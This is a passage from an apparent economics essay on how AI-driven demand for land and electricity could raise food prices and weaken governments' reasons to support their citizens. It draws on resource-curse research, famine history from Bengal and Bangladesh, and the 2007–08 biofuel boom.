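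### Whether states would still need their citizens

A government that could afford to support everyone might not want to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. States funded schools and extended political rights in part because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing and administration, governments would lose many of these reasons to look after people.

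*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such governments to oil states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Many of these states have done badly at raising ordinary people's living standards, a pattern known as the resource curse.

The record of oil states is mixed, however. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

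Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generous welfare to the threat of rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, which gave its rulers a reason to win people over. This is only partly reassuring, because both Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make revolt much harder.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, question whether oil and minerals generally damage politics. They suggest the effect may exist only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s. The United States and Canada industrialized with the help of resource revenue and remained democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

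Voters don't have to be economically useful to have influence. Governments still pay pensions to retired people, who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less and less as politicians rely on AI systems to advise them and write the laws. Their argument is strongest for autocracies and for democracies that wait to act until most people have lost their economic importance. If voters win a right to an income while governments still depend on their work and taxes, that right would be harder to take away.

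The size of the payments may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively.

Scarce land would also make neglecting people more tempting for a government than it is in most oil states. In the last row of the rent-tax table, feeding 100 people takes 51 percent of all rent, so a government that no longer needed those people would have a lot to gain by neglecting them.

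### Countries without AI companies

A government can't easily tax AI profits that go to another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that AI owners collect about an eighth of output, a figure it treats as conservative, and varies the share of the AI that foreigners own. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

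Such a country could still tax land, energy and consumption. If foreign AI companies bid up the price of its land, the government can tax the rents even if the landowners live abroad, because the land is within its borders. If the companies don't want its land, the land stays cheap and people can grow food on it.

Countries that import most of their food and energy are in the worst position. Suppose the region with 100 people had only 20 acres. At a bid of $1,000 an acre, its total rent would be $20,000 and food for everyone would cost $60,000, so even a 100 percent tax on rent would pay for only a third of the food. At $10,000 an acre, the rent would be $200,000 and the food would cost $510,000, so the shortfall would grow from $40,000 to $310,000.

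Those people would need help from abroad or some other export to pay for their food. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that when one country lowers its trade barriers, the change in world prices can hurt other countries, and that only payments between countries can make up for it. But people in a country without AI companies can't vote in the country that collects the tax.

### Competition between states

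Countries that want AI investment may compete to tax it lightly. Drago and Laine argue that a state taxing AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push governments in the same direction.

This is a serious problem for taxes on computing power or profits, because companies can move their data centers and report their profits elsewhere. It matters much less for a tax on land rent. In the example, the solar company pays $1,000 an acre with or without the tax, which comes out of the landowner's share, so the tax gives the company no reason to leave. A government could still give up the revenue by offering companies public land or cheap power to attract them.

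A limit on AI's land use is harder for one country to maintain alone. Companies could build on farmland in other countries instead. This would raise food prices on the world market, and people in the country with the limit would also pay more unless their government restricted exports or subsidized food.

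## How high the price of farmland and energy could go

The solar company in the earlier examples bid $1,000 a year for an acre of farmland. Real companies in Illinois already offer that much or more. AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026) describes a survey covering the first half of 2026, in which nearly two thirds of the managers who answered the question reported offers of $1,000 to $1,999 an acre for new solar or wind leases, and most of the others reported $2,000 to $2,999. Illinois farmers pay an average of $261 an acre to rent cropland, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026).

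Solar companies can pay several times what farmers can for land, but farmers still work nearly all of it. Whether they keep it depends on how much land machines need and where else the machines' owners can find it.

### What an acre earns

The table compares an acre of grain with an acre of solar panels in the United States. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

| Use of the land | Yearly output per acre | Price | Revenue per acre | Revenue per hectare |
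|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 47.9 bushels | $6.20 a bushel | $297 | $730 |
| Corn | 179.6 bushels | $4.60 a bushel | $826 | $2,040 |
| Solar panels | 394 MWh | $61.40 per MWh | $24,200 | $60,000 |

The yields are government forecasts for the 2026 harvest, taken from AgriNews (2026) for wheat and Tenney's *November WASDE* (2026) for corn. The grain prices are forecasts of what farmers will receive, from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Wheat Outlook* (2026) and AgUpdate's *Higher Brazil production absorbed by domestic use*. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) estimates the output of solar farms whose panels follow the sun. The power price is the average for US solar contracts in the second quarter of 2026, from TaiyangNews' *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens*.

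An acre of solar panels brings in 29 times as much as an acre of corn and 81 times as much as an acre of wheat, but nearly all of that money pays for the panels and their installation. Berkeley Lab (2025), a US government research laboratory, estimates that power from large solar farms cost an average of $60 per MWh in 2024, before tax credits. A lease of $1,500 an acre comes to about $4 per MWh, or 6 percent of revenue.

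A solar company can lease farmland for much less than the crops sell for, because landowners compare the rent with their profit from farming, which is much smaller than their sales. Stid, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of agrisolar co-location on the food–energy–water nexus and economic security*, studied 925 solar installations on former cropland in California's Central Valley. On the large solar farms, landowners received about $785 an acre in rent and gave up crops worth about $1,350, but they still came out ahead because they saved about $1,550 in farming costs. Under the study's most pessimistic assumptions, they lost about $175 an acre.

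### What solar rents would add to the price of food

Suppose every grain farmer had to pay $1,500 an acre because any landowner could get that much from a solar company. A bushel of corn or wheat contains about 92,000 kilocalories, and a person who eats 2,400 a day needs 876,000 a year. An acre of corn therefore feeds about 19 people and an acre of wheat about 5, if people eat the grain themselves instead of feeding it to animals. If farmers passed on the whole increase,

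extra food cost per person = (solar rent − farm rent) ÷ people fed per acre.

For corn on Illinois land, the increase is $1,239 ÷ 19, or $65 a year (18 cents a day). For wheat on land that now rents for $160 an acre, the US average, it is $1,340 ÷ 5, or $268 a year (73 cents a day). At a rent of $3,000 an acre, the increases would be 39 cents a day for corn and $1.56 for wheat.

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, measured in 2021 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries. An extra 73 cents is about a quarter of that. The burden could be heavier, because in many poor countries $3.00 in these adjusted dollars is worth less than $1.50 at market exchange rates, while grain on the world market costs roughly the same for everyone. A family at the poverty line that bought all its wheat could lose half its income to the higher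 rent.

If all farmland rented for what solar developers pay today, food prices would rise enough to cause hunger among the world's poorest people. Most households in rich countries could afford the increase.

### Why the rents haven't spread

The average rent for US cropland fell by $1 an acre in 2026, and the average price of cropland rose just 3.3 percent. In Indiana, Purdue University (2026) found that average farmland cost $12,121 an acre in June, slightly less than a year earlier. "Transition" land, which is leaving farming, cost $27,260 an acre, also less than a year earlier. Buyers pay a lot for particular parcels without raising the price of farmland in general. Solar companies are looking at many such parcels, though. Twelve percent of US farmers surveyed in March 2026 had discussed a solar lease in the previous six months, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmer Sentiment Improves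 in March Despite Iran War Cost Increases* (2026).

Ricardo's theory of rent explains why high bids for land can stay local. A site earns rent only for its advantage over the best site that nobody is using. Suppose desert land is almost free, but delivering power from it costs $5 more per MWh. At 394 MWh an acre, a solar company will pay up to 394 × $5 = $1,970 an acre for farmland near a power line. If landowners ask for more, the company builds in the desert. The Illinois offers are about the size we would expect if companies were paying for convenience while cheaper land remained available.

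Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, would also need very little land for their power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that their electricity use will rise from 485 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 950 billion in 2030. Solar farms like those in the table could supply the 2025 amount from 1.2 million acres and the 2030 amount from 2.4 million, which is 0.06 percent of the world's roughly 3.9 billion acres of cropland. Cloudier sites and battery losses might double the area, but the electricity figures also include data centers that do no AI work.

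Other constraints hold back construction before land does. The IEA lists slow grid connections, overstretched planning systems and a shortage of the memory used in AI chips. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

The solar industry has too few buyers at good prices when its panels produce most. According to PV Tech, the research firm BNEF expects companies to build less new solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025, which would be the first annual decline. A BNEF analyst blames low power prices when many solar farms produce at once, and orders from grid operators to cut output.

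### What happens when cheap sites run out

If companies had used up the deserts and poor land, they would have to compete with each other for fields. The most they could pay would then be

highest rent per acre = MWh per acre × (price of power − other costs per MWh).

The next table holds those other costs at $60 per MWh. The last two columns show how much of this rent would go into the cost of one person's food for a day.

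| Price of power per MWh | Highest solar rent per acre | Rent in a day's corn | Rent in a day's wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $1,970 | $0.28 | $1.08 |
| $80 | $7,880 | $1.14 | $4.32 |
| $120 | $23,640 | $3.41 | $12.95 |

A small increase in the price of power makes food much more expensive here because an acre of panels produces so much electricity. At $80 per MWh, power sells for only 2 cents per kilowatt-hour more than it costs to produce, but the land rent included in the price of a day's wheat is more than the World Bank's daily poverty line.

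Such an increase would add little to AI companies' costs. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses the output of about 22,000 acres of solar panels. If its buildings and chips cost $50 billion and last ten years, they cost $5 billion a year. Paying $80 per MWh for power instead of $60 would add $175 million a year, or 3.5 percent of that $5 billion. The company would have little reason to use less power, even if land rents were high enough that many people couldn't afford bread.

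The table applies only if there are no spare sites. As long as companies can build elsewhere, a power price of $80 would attract new solar farms until the price fell back toward their costs. But sites far from a power line don't help until somebody connects them, so farmland near the grid could become expensive while most of the desert was still empty.

### What could hold food prices down

People could get the same calories from much less land. Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* cites an estimate that a plant-based diet would reduce humanity's need for arable land by 75 percent. If land became scarce, meat would become expensive first, and farmers could sell grain to people instead of feeding it to animals. This would help the poor only if richer people ate less meat as its price rose. If they kept buying it, they would be competing with the poor for the same fields, as the solar companies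 are.

Higher yields proportionally reduce the rent in each person's food, so a crop that feeds twice as many people per acre halves it. Farmers can also grow crops beneath or between solar panels. A German standard that Stid and colleagues describe requires such farms to lose less than a third of their normal harvest. These farms are still rare in the Central Valley, where most solar companies replace the crops entirely.

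Food can also be produced in buildings, without farmland, but growing staple crops under lamps would take a lot of electricity. The best plants store only about 1 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, according to Casey Handmer, who reviewed Clamons' article. Plants can do better under lamps, because lamps can give off only the colors that plants use. If plants under lamps turned 3 percent of the electricity into food, one person's food would take 93 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost $5.71 at the solar price in the first table. The same calories cost about 12 cents as corn and 16 cents as wheat, at the prices farmers receive.

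Growing microbes for food could take much less land than growing crops. In *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, Leger, Matassa and colleagues modeled a factory that uses solar power to capture carbon dioxide from the air and to make hydrogen or a simple fuel such as methanol. The factory feeds these to microbes, then processes the microbes into food. TABLE reports that, per acre, the modeled factory produces more than ten times as much protein and at least twice as many calories as any staple crop.

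Growing food this way would take roughly 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity per 1,000 kilocalories, ten times the energy the food contains. This assumes that all the power from an acre of panels, 394,000 kilowatt-hours a year, goes into microbes that yield twice the calories of an acre of US corn, or about 33 million kilocalories. If they yield more than that, the food would take less electricity. At 12 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 kilocalories, a day's food would take 29 kilowatt-hours, and the electricity alone would cost $1.76. That is over ten times the price of the same calories as grain, and more than half the World Bank's poverty line.

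Microbial food is closer to competing as a source of protein. MicroBites' *Plant protein or microbial protein, which is better?* (2021) reports an estimated cost of $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, compared with about $1 for soybean meal, $5 for pea protein and $7 for whey. Someone who needed 50 grams of protein a day could get it for 20 to 25 cents. The industry barely exists, so costs would probably be higher at the first factories.

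If microbial food became common, it would put a ceiling on food prices that no rise in the price of farmland could lift. But the ceiling would rise with the price of power:

electricity cost of a day's food = 29 kilowatt-hours × price per kilowatt-hour.

At $120 per MWh, the electricity for one person's food would cost about $3.40 a day, which is about the same as the land rent for a day's corn in the second table and about a quarter of the rent for a day's wheat. If AI companies bid the price up to $500 per MWh, the daily cost would be about $14. A person living on this food would compete with machines for electricity instead of farmland, using about 1.2 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as one high-end AI chip.

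Ordinary crops also depend on the price of energy, though much less. In May 2026, the Iran war was supporting grain prices because more expensive energy and fertilizer threatened farm production, according to Zawya's *GRAINS-Wheat pauses after rally on US crop forecast as Trump-Xi summit looms*.

### How fast demand would have to grow

Clamons estimates that crops, solar panels, wild plants and plankton together capture only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface. He calculates that solar power, at its current growth rate, could match today's electricity demand around 2040 and by about 2070 would need more sunlight than the whole Earth receives. He expects growth to level off before then.

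Farmland would come under pressure well before that limit. Suppose solar companies can cheaply use a billion acres of desert and other poor land, which is less than half the area of the Sahara. The table shows how long data centers would take to fill that land if they ran entirely on solar power, starting from the 1.2 million acres they would have needed in 2025.

| Yearly growth in electricity use | Years to fill a billion acres | Land needed in the final year |
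|---|---|---|
| 17% | 43 | 145 million acres |
| 25% | 30 | 200 million acres |
| 50% | 17 | 333 million acres |
| 100% | 10 | 500 million acres |

According to the IEA, data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and those focused on AI used 50 percent more. The agency expects use by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, which is about 25 percent a year. We can't tell from today's figures whether such growth could continue for decades, but if the economy doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, solar panels could fill the desert within a generation. Nuclear power would delay this because it needs much less land.

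The last column is a reason to doubt that companies could build solar farms across the desert fast enough to meet demand. All the world's solar capacity today would fit on about 5 million acres of farms like those in the first table. At 50 percent growth, companies would eventually have to build on more than 60 times that area in a single year. If they couldn't, the price of power would rise even though there was still plenty of empty land.

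Suppose AI companies want 50 percent more power each year, but builders can expand the supply by only 25 percent a year. After five years, buyers would want 7.6 times as much power as at the start if the price hadn't changed, but only 3.1 times as much would be available. The price would have to rise until buyers cut the amount they wanted by about 60 percent. Many of the buyers who cut back would be households, because they have less money than AI companies.

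If construction can catch up with demand, electricity prices can't stay above the cost of new power stations for long. pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) reports that large solar farms with batteries produce power for $61 to $156 per MWh. Solar costs rose 18 percent in a year but are still 81 percent lower than when the investment bank Lazard began publishing its estimates nearly 20 years ago. A US household that uses 10.6 MWh a year would pay about $1,000 more if the price per MWh rose from $61.40 to $156. Most American families could probably manage that, but a family that lived on microbial food would also pay nearly $1,000 more a year for the electricity to make each person's meals.

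Robots could speed up construction, and if they built solar farms and power lines as fast as data centers, the price of power could stay near the cost of supplying it until the cheap land ran out. Permits could still cause delays. Food prices would be at risk of rising soonest if AI grew very quickly while governments took years to approve new power lines, because companies would then bid for farmland that already had power lines.

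## What famines show about starvation where food is available

In the example of the solar company, people went hungry beside land that could have fed them, because someone else could pay more for it. Economists and historians have argued since the 1970s about whether anything like this has happened on a large scale.

### Entitlements and the price of food

Sen (1981) begins *Poverty and Famines* by distinguishing starvation, in which some people don't have enough to eat, from a shortage of food. A person's entitlement, as defined earlier, covers every combination of goods they could legally obtain, given what they own and their ability to work. If none of those combinations includes enough food, the person will starve unless they receive charity or steal.

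For someone who sells one thing and buys food with the money,

food they can buy = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food.

A laborer who sells days of work or a barber who sells haircuts can go hungry because customers buy less, because they pay less, or because food becomes more expensive. The total supply of food affects them only indirectly, as when a bad harvest raises the price of food and sometimes reduces the amount of work available.

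A sharecropper, who keeps part of the crop, may be as poor in an ordinary year as a laborer who works for cash. But if the price of rice triples, the sharecropper can eat rice from the field while the laborer can buy only a third as much as before.

The theory covers only deprivation within the law. It leaves out looting, and also people who refuse food they could afford.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people. In 1942 Japan occupied Burma, which had supplied some of Bengal's rice. A cyclone, floods and a fungal disease then damaged the main winter crop, which was 17 percent smaller than the average of the previous four years.

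Sen estimated from harvests and imports that the supply of rice in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years but 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After including wheat and adjusting for population growth, he found that food per person was about 9 percent higher than in 1941.

But wages fell far behind prices. The table uses Sen's figures for the wages of male farm laborers and the price of rice around the town of Bolpur. A seer is about two pounds.

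| Month | Rice, rupees per seer | Daily wage, rupees | Rice a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 5.3 lb |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 lb |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.3 lb |
| August 1943 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.7 lb |
| December 1943 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 4.2 lb |

A pound of rice a day provides less than 2,000 kilocalories, so in May 1943 a laborer's pay could barely feed one adult. It left almost nothing for children or for days without work.

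Surveys of villages after the famine found that 9.6 percent of fishing families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, along with 4.6 percent of farm laborers' families and 3.8 percent of craft workers' families, but only 1.3 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. In five villages in the Faridpur district, the famine wiped out 40 percent of farm laborers' families and 6 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families.

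For fishing families, prices were only part of the problem. The government had removed boats from much of the river delta so that an invading Japanese army couldn't use them, which took away many people's livelihoods.

The official inquiry into the Bengal famine estimated about 1.5 million deaths. Sen calculates that the inquiry's method gives about three million, and Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* gives two to three million. Many victims died of cholera, malaria and smallpox, and monthly deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst hunger had passed.

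Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government spent heavily on the war and printed much of the money, so soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food. In Calcutta, the center of war production, public and private schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependents. From March 1943 the government bought rice in the countryside at market prices to supply the city. Farmers and traders who expected prices to keep rising held on to their stocks. Some people starved in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected.

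### Whether Bengal had enough rice

Other researchers doubt that food was plentiful. Bowbrick set out to refute this account in *The causes of famine* (1986) and was still attacking it in *Toxic Famine Research* (2020). He objects, among other things, to the harvest figures. According to *Amartya Sen, the Bengal Famine and the Nobel Prize*, the crop forecasts behind them were wild guesses by people who hadn't seen the crop, and officials later adjusted the forecasts for their own convenience.

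The historian Mark Tauger cited the plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan, who reported that the fungal disease destroyed up to 90 percent of some varieties of rice. We can't calculate the whole province's loss from figures for some varieties, but losses that large make a shortfall of only 5 percent harder to believe.

Bowbrick also doubts that war workers could have caused a famine by buying more food, arguing in *How Amartya Sen's Theory Causes Famines* that no group could have eaten enough extra food to starve millions. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* asks how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have multiplied the price of grain for 60 million people.

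If four million war workers and dependents each ate a quarter more, together they would eat the rations of another million people. If the other 56 million shared the loss equally, each would eat 1.8 percent less, which is far from a famine. If the loss fell entirely on the poorest six million, they would eat about 17 percent less. Bowbrick rejects the idea that the poorest would bear the whole loss, because two thirds of Bengal's population went hungry.

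Officials who searched for hoards found few, though hoarding could have kept much more food from the poor than extra eating did. Ó Gráda's *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* describes a search of the countryside in June 1943 and another of Calcutta in August. The rural stocks came to a little over 300,000 tons, about 3 percent of a normal year's rice, and hardly any of that was surplus. Calcutta had enough for about a month. Prices fell when the next harvest came in, but less than we would expect if merchants had been holding large stocks.

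Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage in Bengal, though nobody can now say how large it was. A leading merchant at the time estimated it at one million tons, about a ninth of normal output. Bengal had little to spare even in ordinary years.

But Ó Gráda agrees with Sen that the shortage alone would not have killed so many people. Other provinces restricted grain exports, so traders couldn't bring in enough rice. In June 1943 a maund of rice (82 pounds) cost about 30 rupees in one Bengal market, 18 in neighboring Bihar and 6 in distant Sind. The war cabinet in London also refused most of the ships that officials in India requested to import grain.

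The critics probably have the better case about the supply of rice. Bengal is therefore weak evidence that people starve in a well-functioning market with plenty of food, since food was scarce and governments blocked trade. It is much stronger evidence about who goes without when food becomes expensive, because families who had to buy rice with their wages were far more likely to be ruined than families who grew it.

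### Bangladesh in 1974

Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, even though more grain was available per person that year than in any other year between 1971 and 1975. According to Sen, farmers produced 11.8 million tons of rice for 1974, 13 percent more than for 1973.

The worst hunger was in three districts, Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, where rice output had risen by 10 to 22 percent. Floods began in late June and took away farm work during the busiest months of the year. Between June and October, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by 58 percent in Rangpur and Sylhet and by 70 percent in Mymensingh. In Mymensingh, the money wage itself fell by almost a third while the price of rice more than doubled.

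Households with little land were much more likely to need help. Those with less than half an acre were a third of the rural population but 81 percent of the households in a survey of people at relief kitchens. They were about 165 times as likely to be there as households with five acres or more.

The evidence for this explanation also has weaknesses. Across all 19 districts, the fall in the rice value of wages was only weakly related to the severity of the famine, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (where 1 is a perfect match). The floods also damaged the crop due at the end of the year. Sen shows in a footnote that counting that crop instead of the previous winter's changes 1974 from a good year to a poor one. Anyone who expected a poor harvest had a reason to hold on to rice, so prices could rise before there was an actual shortage.

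Food imports might have reassured buyers, but in September and October they were less than a fifth of their level in the same months of 1973. The United States had threatened to cut off food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba, and the aid resumed only after Bangladesh gave in.

The government counted 26,000 deaths. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose data Sen uses, estimated about a million between August 1974 and January 1975, and another half million over the following year.

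Bangladesh is therefore better evidence than Bengal that people can starve while their country has food. But rice there became more expensive at the same time as laborers lost work, so the famine did not require newly rich buyers to outbid them.

### Food exports from Ireland and India

During the Irish famine of the 1840s, which killed about a million people, ships kept carrying food from Ireland to England. Sen finds this unsurprising because markets respond to what people can pay. Food can leave a hungry region if customers elsewhere have more money.

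Exports alone give a misleading picture of Ireland's food supply, however. In 1846 Ireland still exported more grain than it imported, but in 1847 it imported roughly 900,000 tons, mostly maize, and exported about 150,000. The exported grain contained much less food than the potatoes that blight had destroyed. Keeping it in the country would have helped most in late 1846, before the large shipments of maize arrived.

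But the poorest families also needed money to buy that grain. They had lived on potatoes from small plots, so the blight took away their food and most of their livelihood. The government relied heavily on public works, which employed more than 700,000 people in March 1847. These workers often earned less than a shilling a day, too little to feed a family at that winter's prices. Many were already weak from hunger when they started breaking stones and building roads.

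British officials in India often expected trade to relieve famines without their help. Sen describes how the governor of Bombay cited Adam Smith in 1812 when he refused to send food to a famine area. During the Orissa famine of 1865–66, a senior official was disappointed that traders brought in little grain, because he thought the urgent demand should have attracted a supply. Smith had argued that trade serves customers efficiently, which doesn't help people who have no money to buy food.

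More than five million people died in the Indian famine of 1876–78 while the country kept exporting grain. The exports were a small part of the country's harvest, so they can't explain the famine on their own. Drought had destroyed crops across much of southern India, and people there lost their work and income. For part of 1877, officials in Madras cut a man's pay on relief works to a pound of grain a day plus a little cash, which wasn't enough for heavy labor.

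Noah Smith's suggestion that cash crops worsened such famines is plausible but hard to test. Cotton or opium poppies can take land from grain, as solar panels do in the earlier example. In an ordinary year, though, a cotton farmer may earn enough to buy more grain than the same field could have grown. Farmers are at risk if the price of their cash crop falls compared with the price of food, as happened to jute growers in Bangladesh and neighboring Assam in 1974. In a drought, they can also lose the cash crop just when food is most expensive, so it is hard to tell how many of the deaths in the late 1800s resulted from the choice of crop.

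### What has stopped famines

Relief requires both food and a way for hungry people to get it. Sen argues that simply moving food into a region doesn't help people who can't pay for it. He also says governments need a large public stock of food to end a famine, whatever caused it.

In British India, a Famine Code dating from 1883 required officials to organize public works and relief once they declared a famine. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the province's governor never declared one, explaining that he didn't have enough food for the rations the code prescribed.

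Price controls didn't solve the problem either. Ó Gráda reports that after Bengal limited the price of rice in August 1943, many dealers closed their shops or couldn't find supplies. On the black market, rice reached 40 rupees a maund in Calcutta and twice that in parts of eastern Bengal.

Helping only some people can make things worse for the rest if the supply of food is fixed. Suppose 1,000 people who normally eat one ration each have to share 900 rations until the next harvest. If everyone shares equally, each person eats a tenth less than normal. If the government gives half of them enough money to keep eating normally, the other half must share the remaining 400 rations, and each eats a fifth less. Calcutta's food schemes protected the city's workers in this way while rural families faced higher prices.

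In the earlier example of a tax on land rent, the transfers avoided this problem because landowners could switch from solar panels back to crops. In a famine, nobody can grow another harvest within weeks, so extra food has to come from stocks or imports.

When food stocks are short, the people who need relief most may get the least. In Bangladesh, nearly 6,000 kitchens fed 4.35 million people at one stage, more than 6 percent of the population. But the daily wheat ration in October was only 452 kilocalories in the kitchens of Mymensingh and Rangpur, compared with 2,069 in Pabna, which the researchers did not class as a famine area.

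Sen credits social security rather than high average incomes for the absence of famine in rich countries. Without social security, large numbers of unemployed people in Britain and the United States would have had nothing to live on. This suggests that a permanent right to an income can prevent starvation even among people whose labor nobody wants to buy, as long as the income keeps up with the price of food.

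Sen has also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press, public meetings and elections force governments to act. Ó Gráda cites research on Indian states by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, which found that governments gave more generous and effective disaster relief where more people read newspapers and voters could hold politicians to account.

Bengal partly fits this claim. Wartime censors hid the full extent of the cyclone's damage for months, and the government closed some opposition newspapers. But Bengal had an elected assembly, where the opposition warned of a shortage. *The Statesman*, Bengal's most influential English-language newspaper, at first repeated the official line and blamed traders, but from August 1943 it published graphic photographs of the victims. Bengalis couldn't vote out the ministers in London who refused to send ships.

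The claim also has possible counterexamples. During its famine, Ireland had members in the British Parliament and newspapers that reported the deaths, although few Irishmen could vote. Bangladesh held an election the year before its famine. Malawi had an elected government when hunger killed at least several hundred people in 2002. Defenders of the claim can reply that none of these was a well-functioning democracy, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning well, no evidence could refute it.

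Elections and a free press make famine relief more likely. They work best when the government needs the votes of hungry people, or when other voters care what happens to them.

### How a lasting bidder differs from a famine

Bowbrick's objection about appetites is much weaker when the competing demand comes from machines. War workers could eat only so much rice, however high their wages, but appetite doesn't limit how much farmland a company might want for solar panels. If the company rented a fifth of a region's farmland, and that land was of average quality, the harvest would fall by about a fifth, far more than the 1.8 percent in the example of the war workers. The biofuel boom of 2007–2008 is a closer precedent in this respect, because appetite doesn't limit the demand for crops as fuel either.

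The famines support the earlier argument that owning land protects people better than savings or a fixed wage. But the potato blight showed that the crop on a small plot can fail, which is another reason to have some income that doesn't depend on the harvest.

These famines were also short compared with the change that AGI might bring. Around Bolpur, a day's wage in May 1943 bought only 24 percent as much rice as in December 1941, but by December 1943 it bought 79 percent as much. In Bangladesh, too, wages started to recover relative to the price of rice in November 1974. Landowners still needed people to bring in the next harvest. If machines did that work more cheaply, people might need relief for the rest of their lives.

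A slower change would give governments and families more time to prepare. Prices in Bengal had been fairly stable for decades, so there was no custom of raising wages when food became more expensive. If land rents rose over 20 years instead of 20 months, farmers could improve yields, governments could adjust benefits, and some families could buy land before it became too expensive. These measures would not help people who had no savings and whose governments did nothing.

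## What biofuels did to food prices in 2007 and 2008

Biofuels are fuels made from plants, mainly ethanol from corn (maize) or sugar cane and biodiesel from vegetable oil. A person who ate nothing but corn would need about 9.5 bushels a year. A distillery can turn that much corn into about 26 gallons of ethanol, enough to fill an ordinary car's tank about twice.

Biofuel production grew quickly in the United States and Europe in the 2000s, and by 2008 world grain prices had more than doubled. People who lived on grain were now competing for it with much richer people who drove cars. Economists disagree about how much of the price rise came from this competition.

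### How fuel came to compete with food

According to the National Research Council's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011), a bushel of corn yields about 2.7 gallons of ethanol and 17.5 pounds of distillers grains, a by-product that farmers feed to animals. The most a distillery can pay for corn is therefore

highest price per bushel = 2.7 × price of ethanol + value of the by-product − other costs.

If expensive oil raises the price of ethanol by 50 cents a gallon, a distillery can pay $1.35 more for a bushel of corn. US policy further raised what distilleries could pay. *A Note on Rising Food Prices*, a World Bank paper (Mitchell 2008), describes a tax credit of 51 cents for each gallon of ethanol that companies blended into gasoline, worth up to $1.38 a bushel. A tariff of 54 cents a gallon kept out cheaper ethanol from Brazil.

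Governments also set minimum amounts for biofuel use. In 2005 the US Congress required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012, and in late 2007 it raised the eventual requirement for corn ethanol to 15 billion gallons a year. The European Union set its members a target of replacing 5.75 percent of their gasoline and diesel with biofuels by 2010, and several cut fuel taxes on biodiesel.

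When a mandate is binding, fuel companies have to buy the same amount of corn however expensive it gets, so other buyers have to absorb any shortage. Suppose farmers normally harvest 100 bushels, of which 40 must go into fuel. If the harvest falls by 10 bushels, the other buyers get 50 bushels instead of 60, a cut of 17 percent. If fuel companies shared the loss proportionally, everyone would get 10 percent less. The National Research Council cites an estimate that inflexible demand for ethanol could make corn prices up to 50 percent more sensitive to bad harvests.

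The next table shows how much US corn went into ethanol, in billions of bushels. The figures come from NDSU's *USDA Supply and Demand Tables for Corn*, and each year starts in September.

| Year | Harvest | Made into ethanol | Share of harvest | Animal feed and unrecorded uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 14% | 6.2 |
| 2006/07 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 20% | 5.6 |
| 2007/08 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 23% | 5.9 |
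| 2008/09 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 30% | 5.2 |
| 2009/10 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 35% | 5.2 |

Turning American corn into ethanol mattered outside the United States because American farmers grew about a third of the world's corn and supplied two thirds of the world's corn exports. Mitchell calculates that ethanol used 70 percent of the increase in world corn production between 2004 and 2007. Biodiesel used about 7 percent of the world's vegetable oil in 2007.

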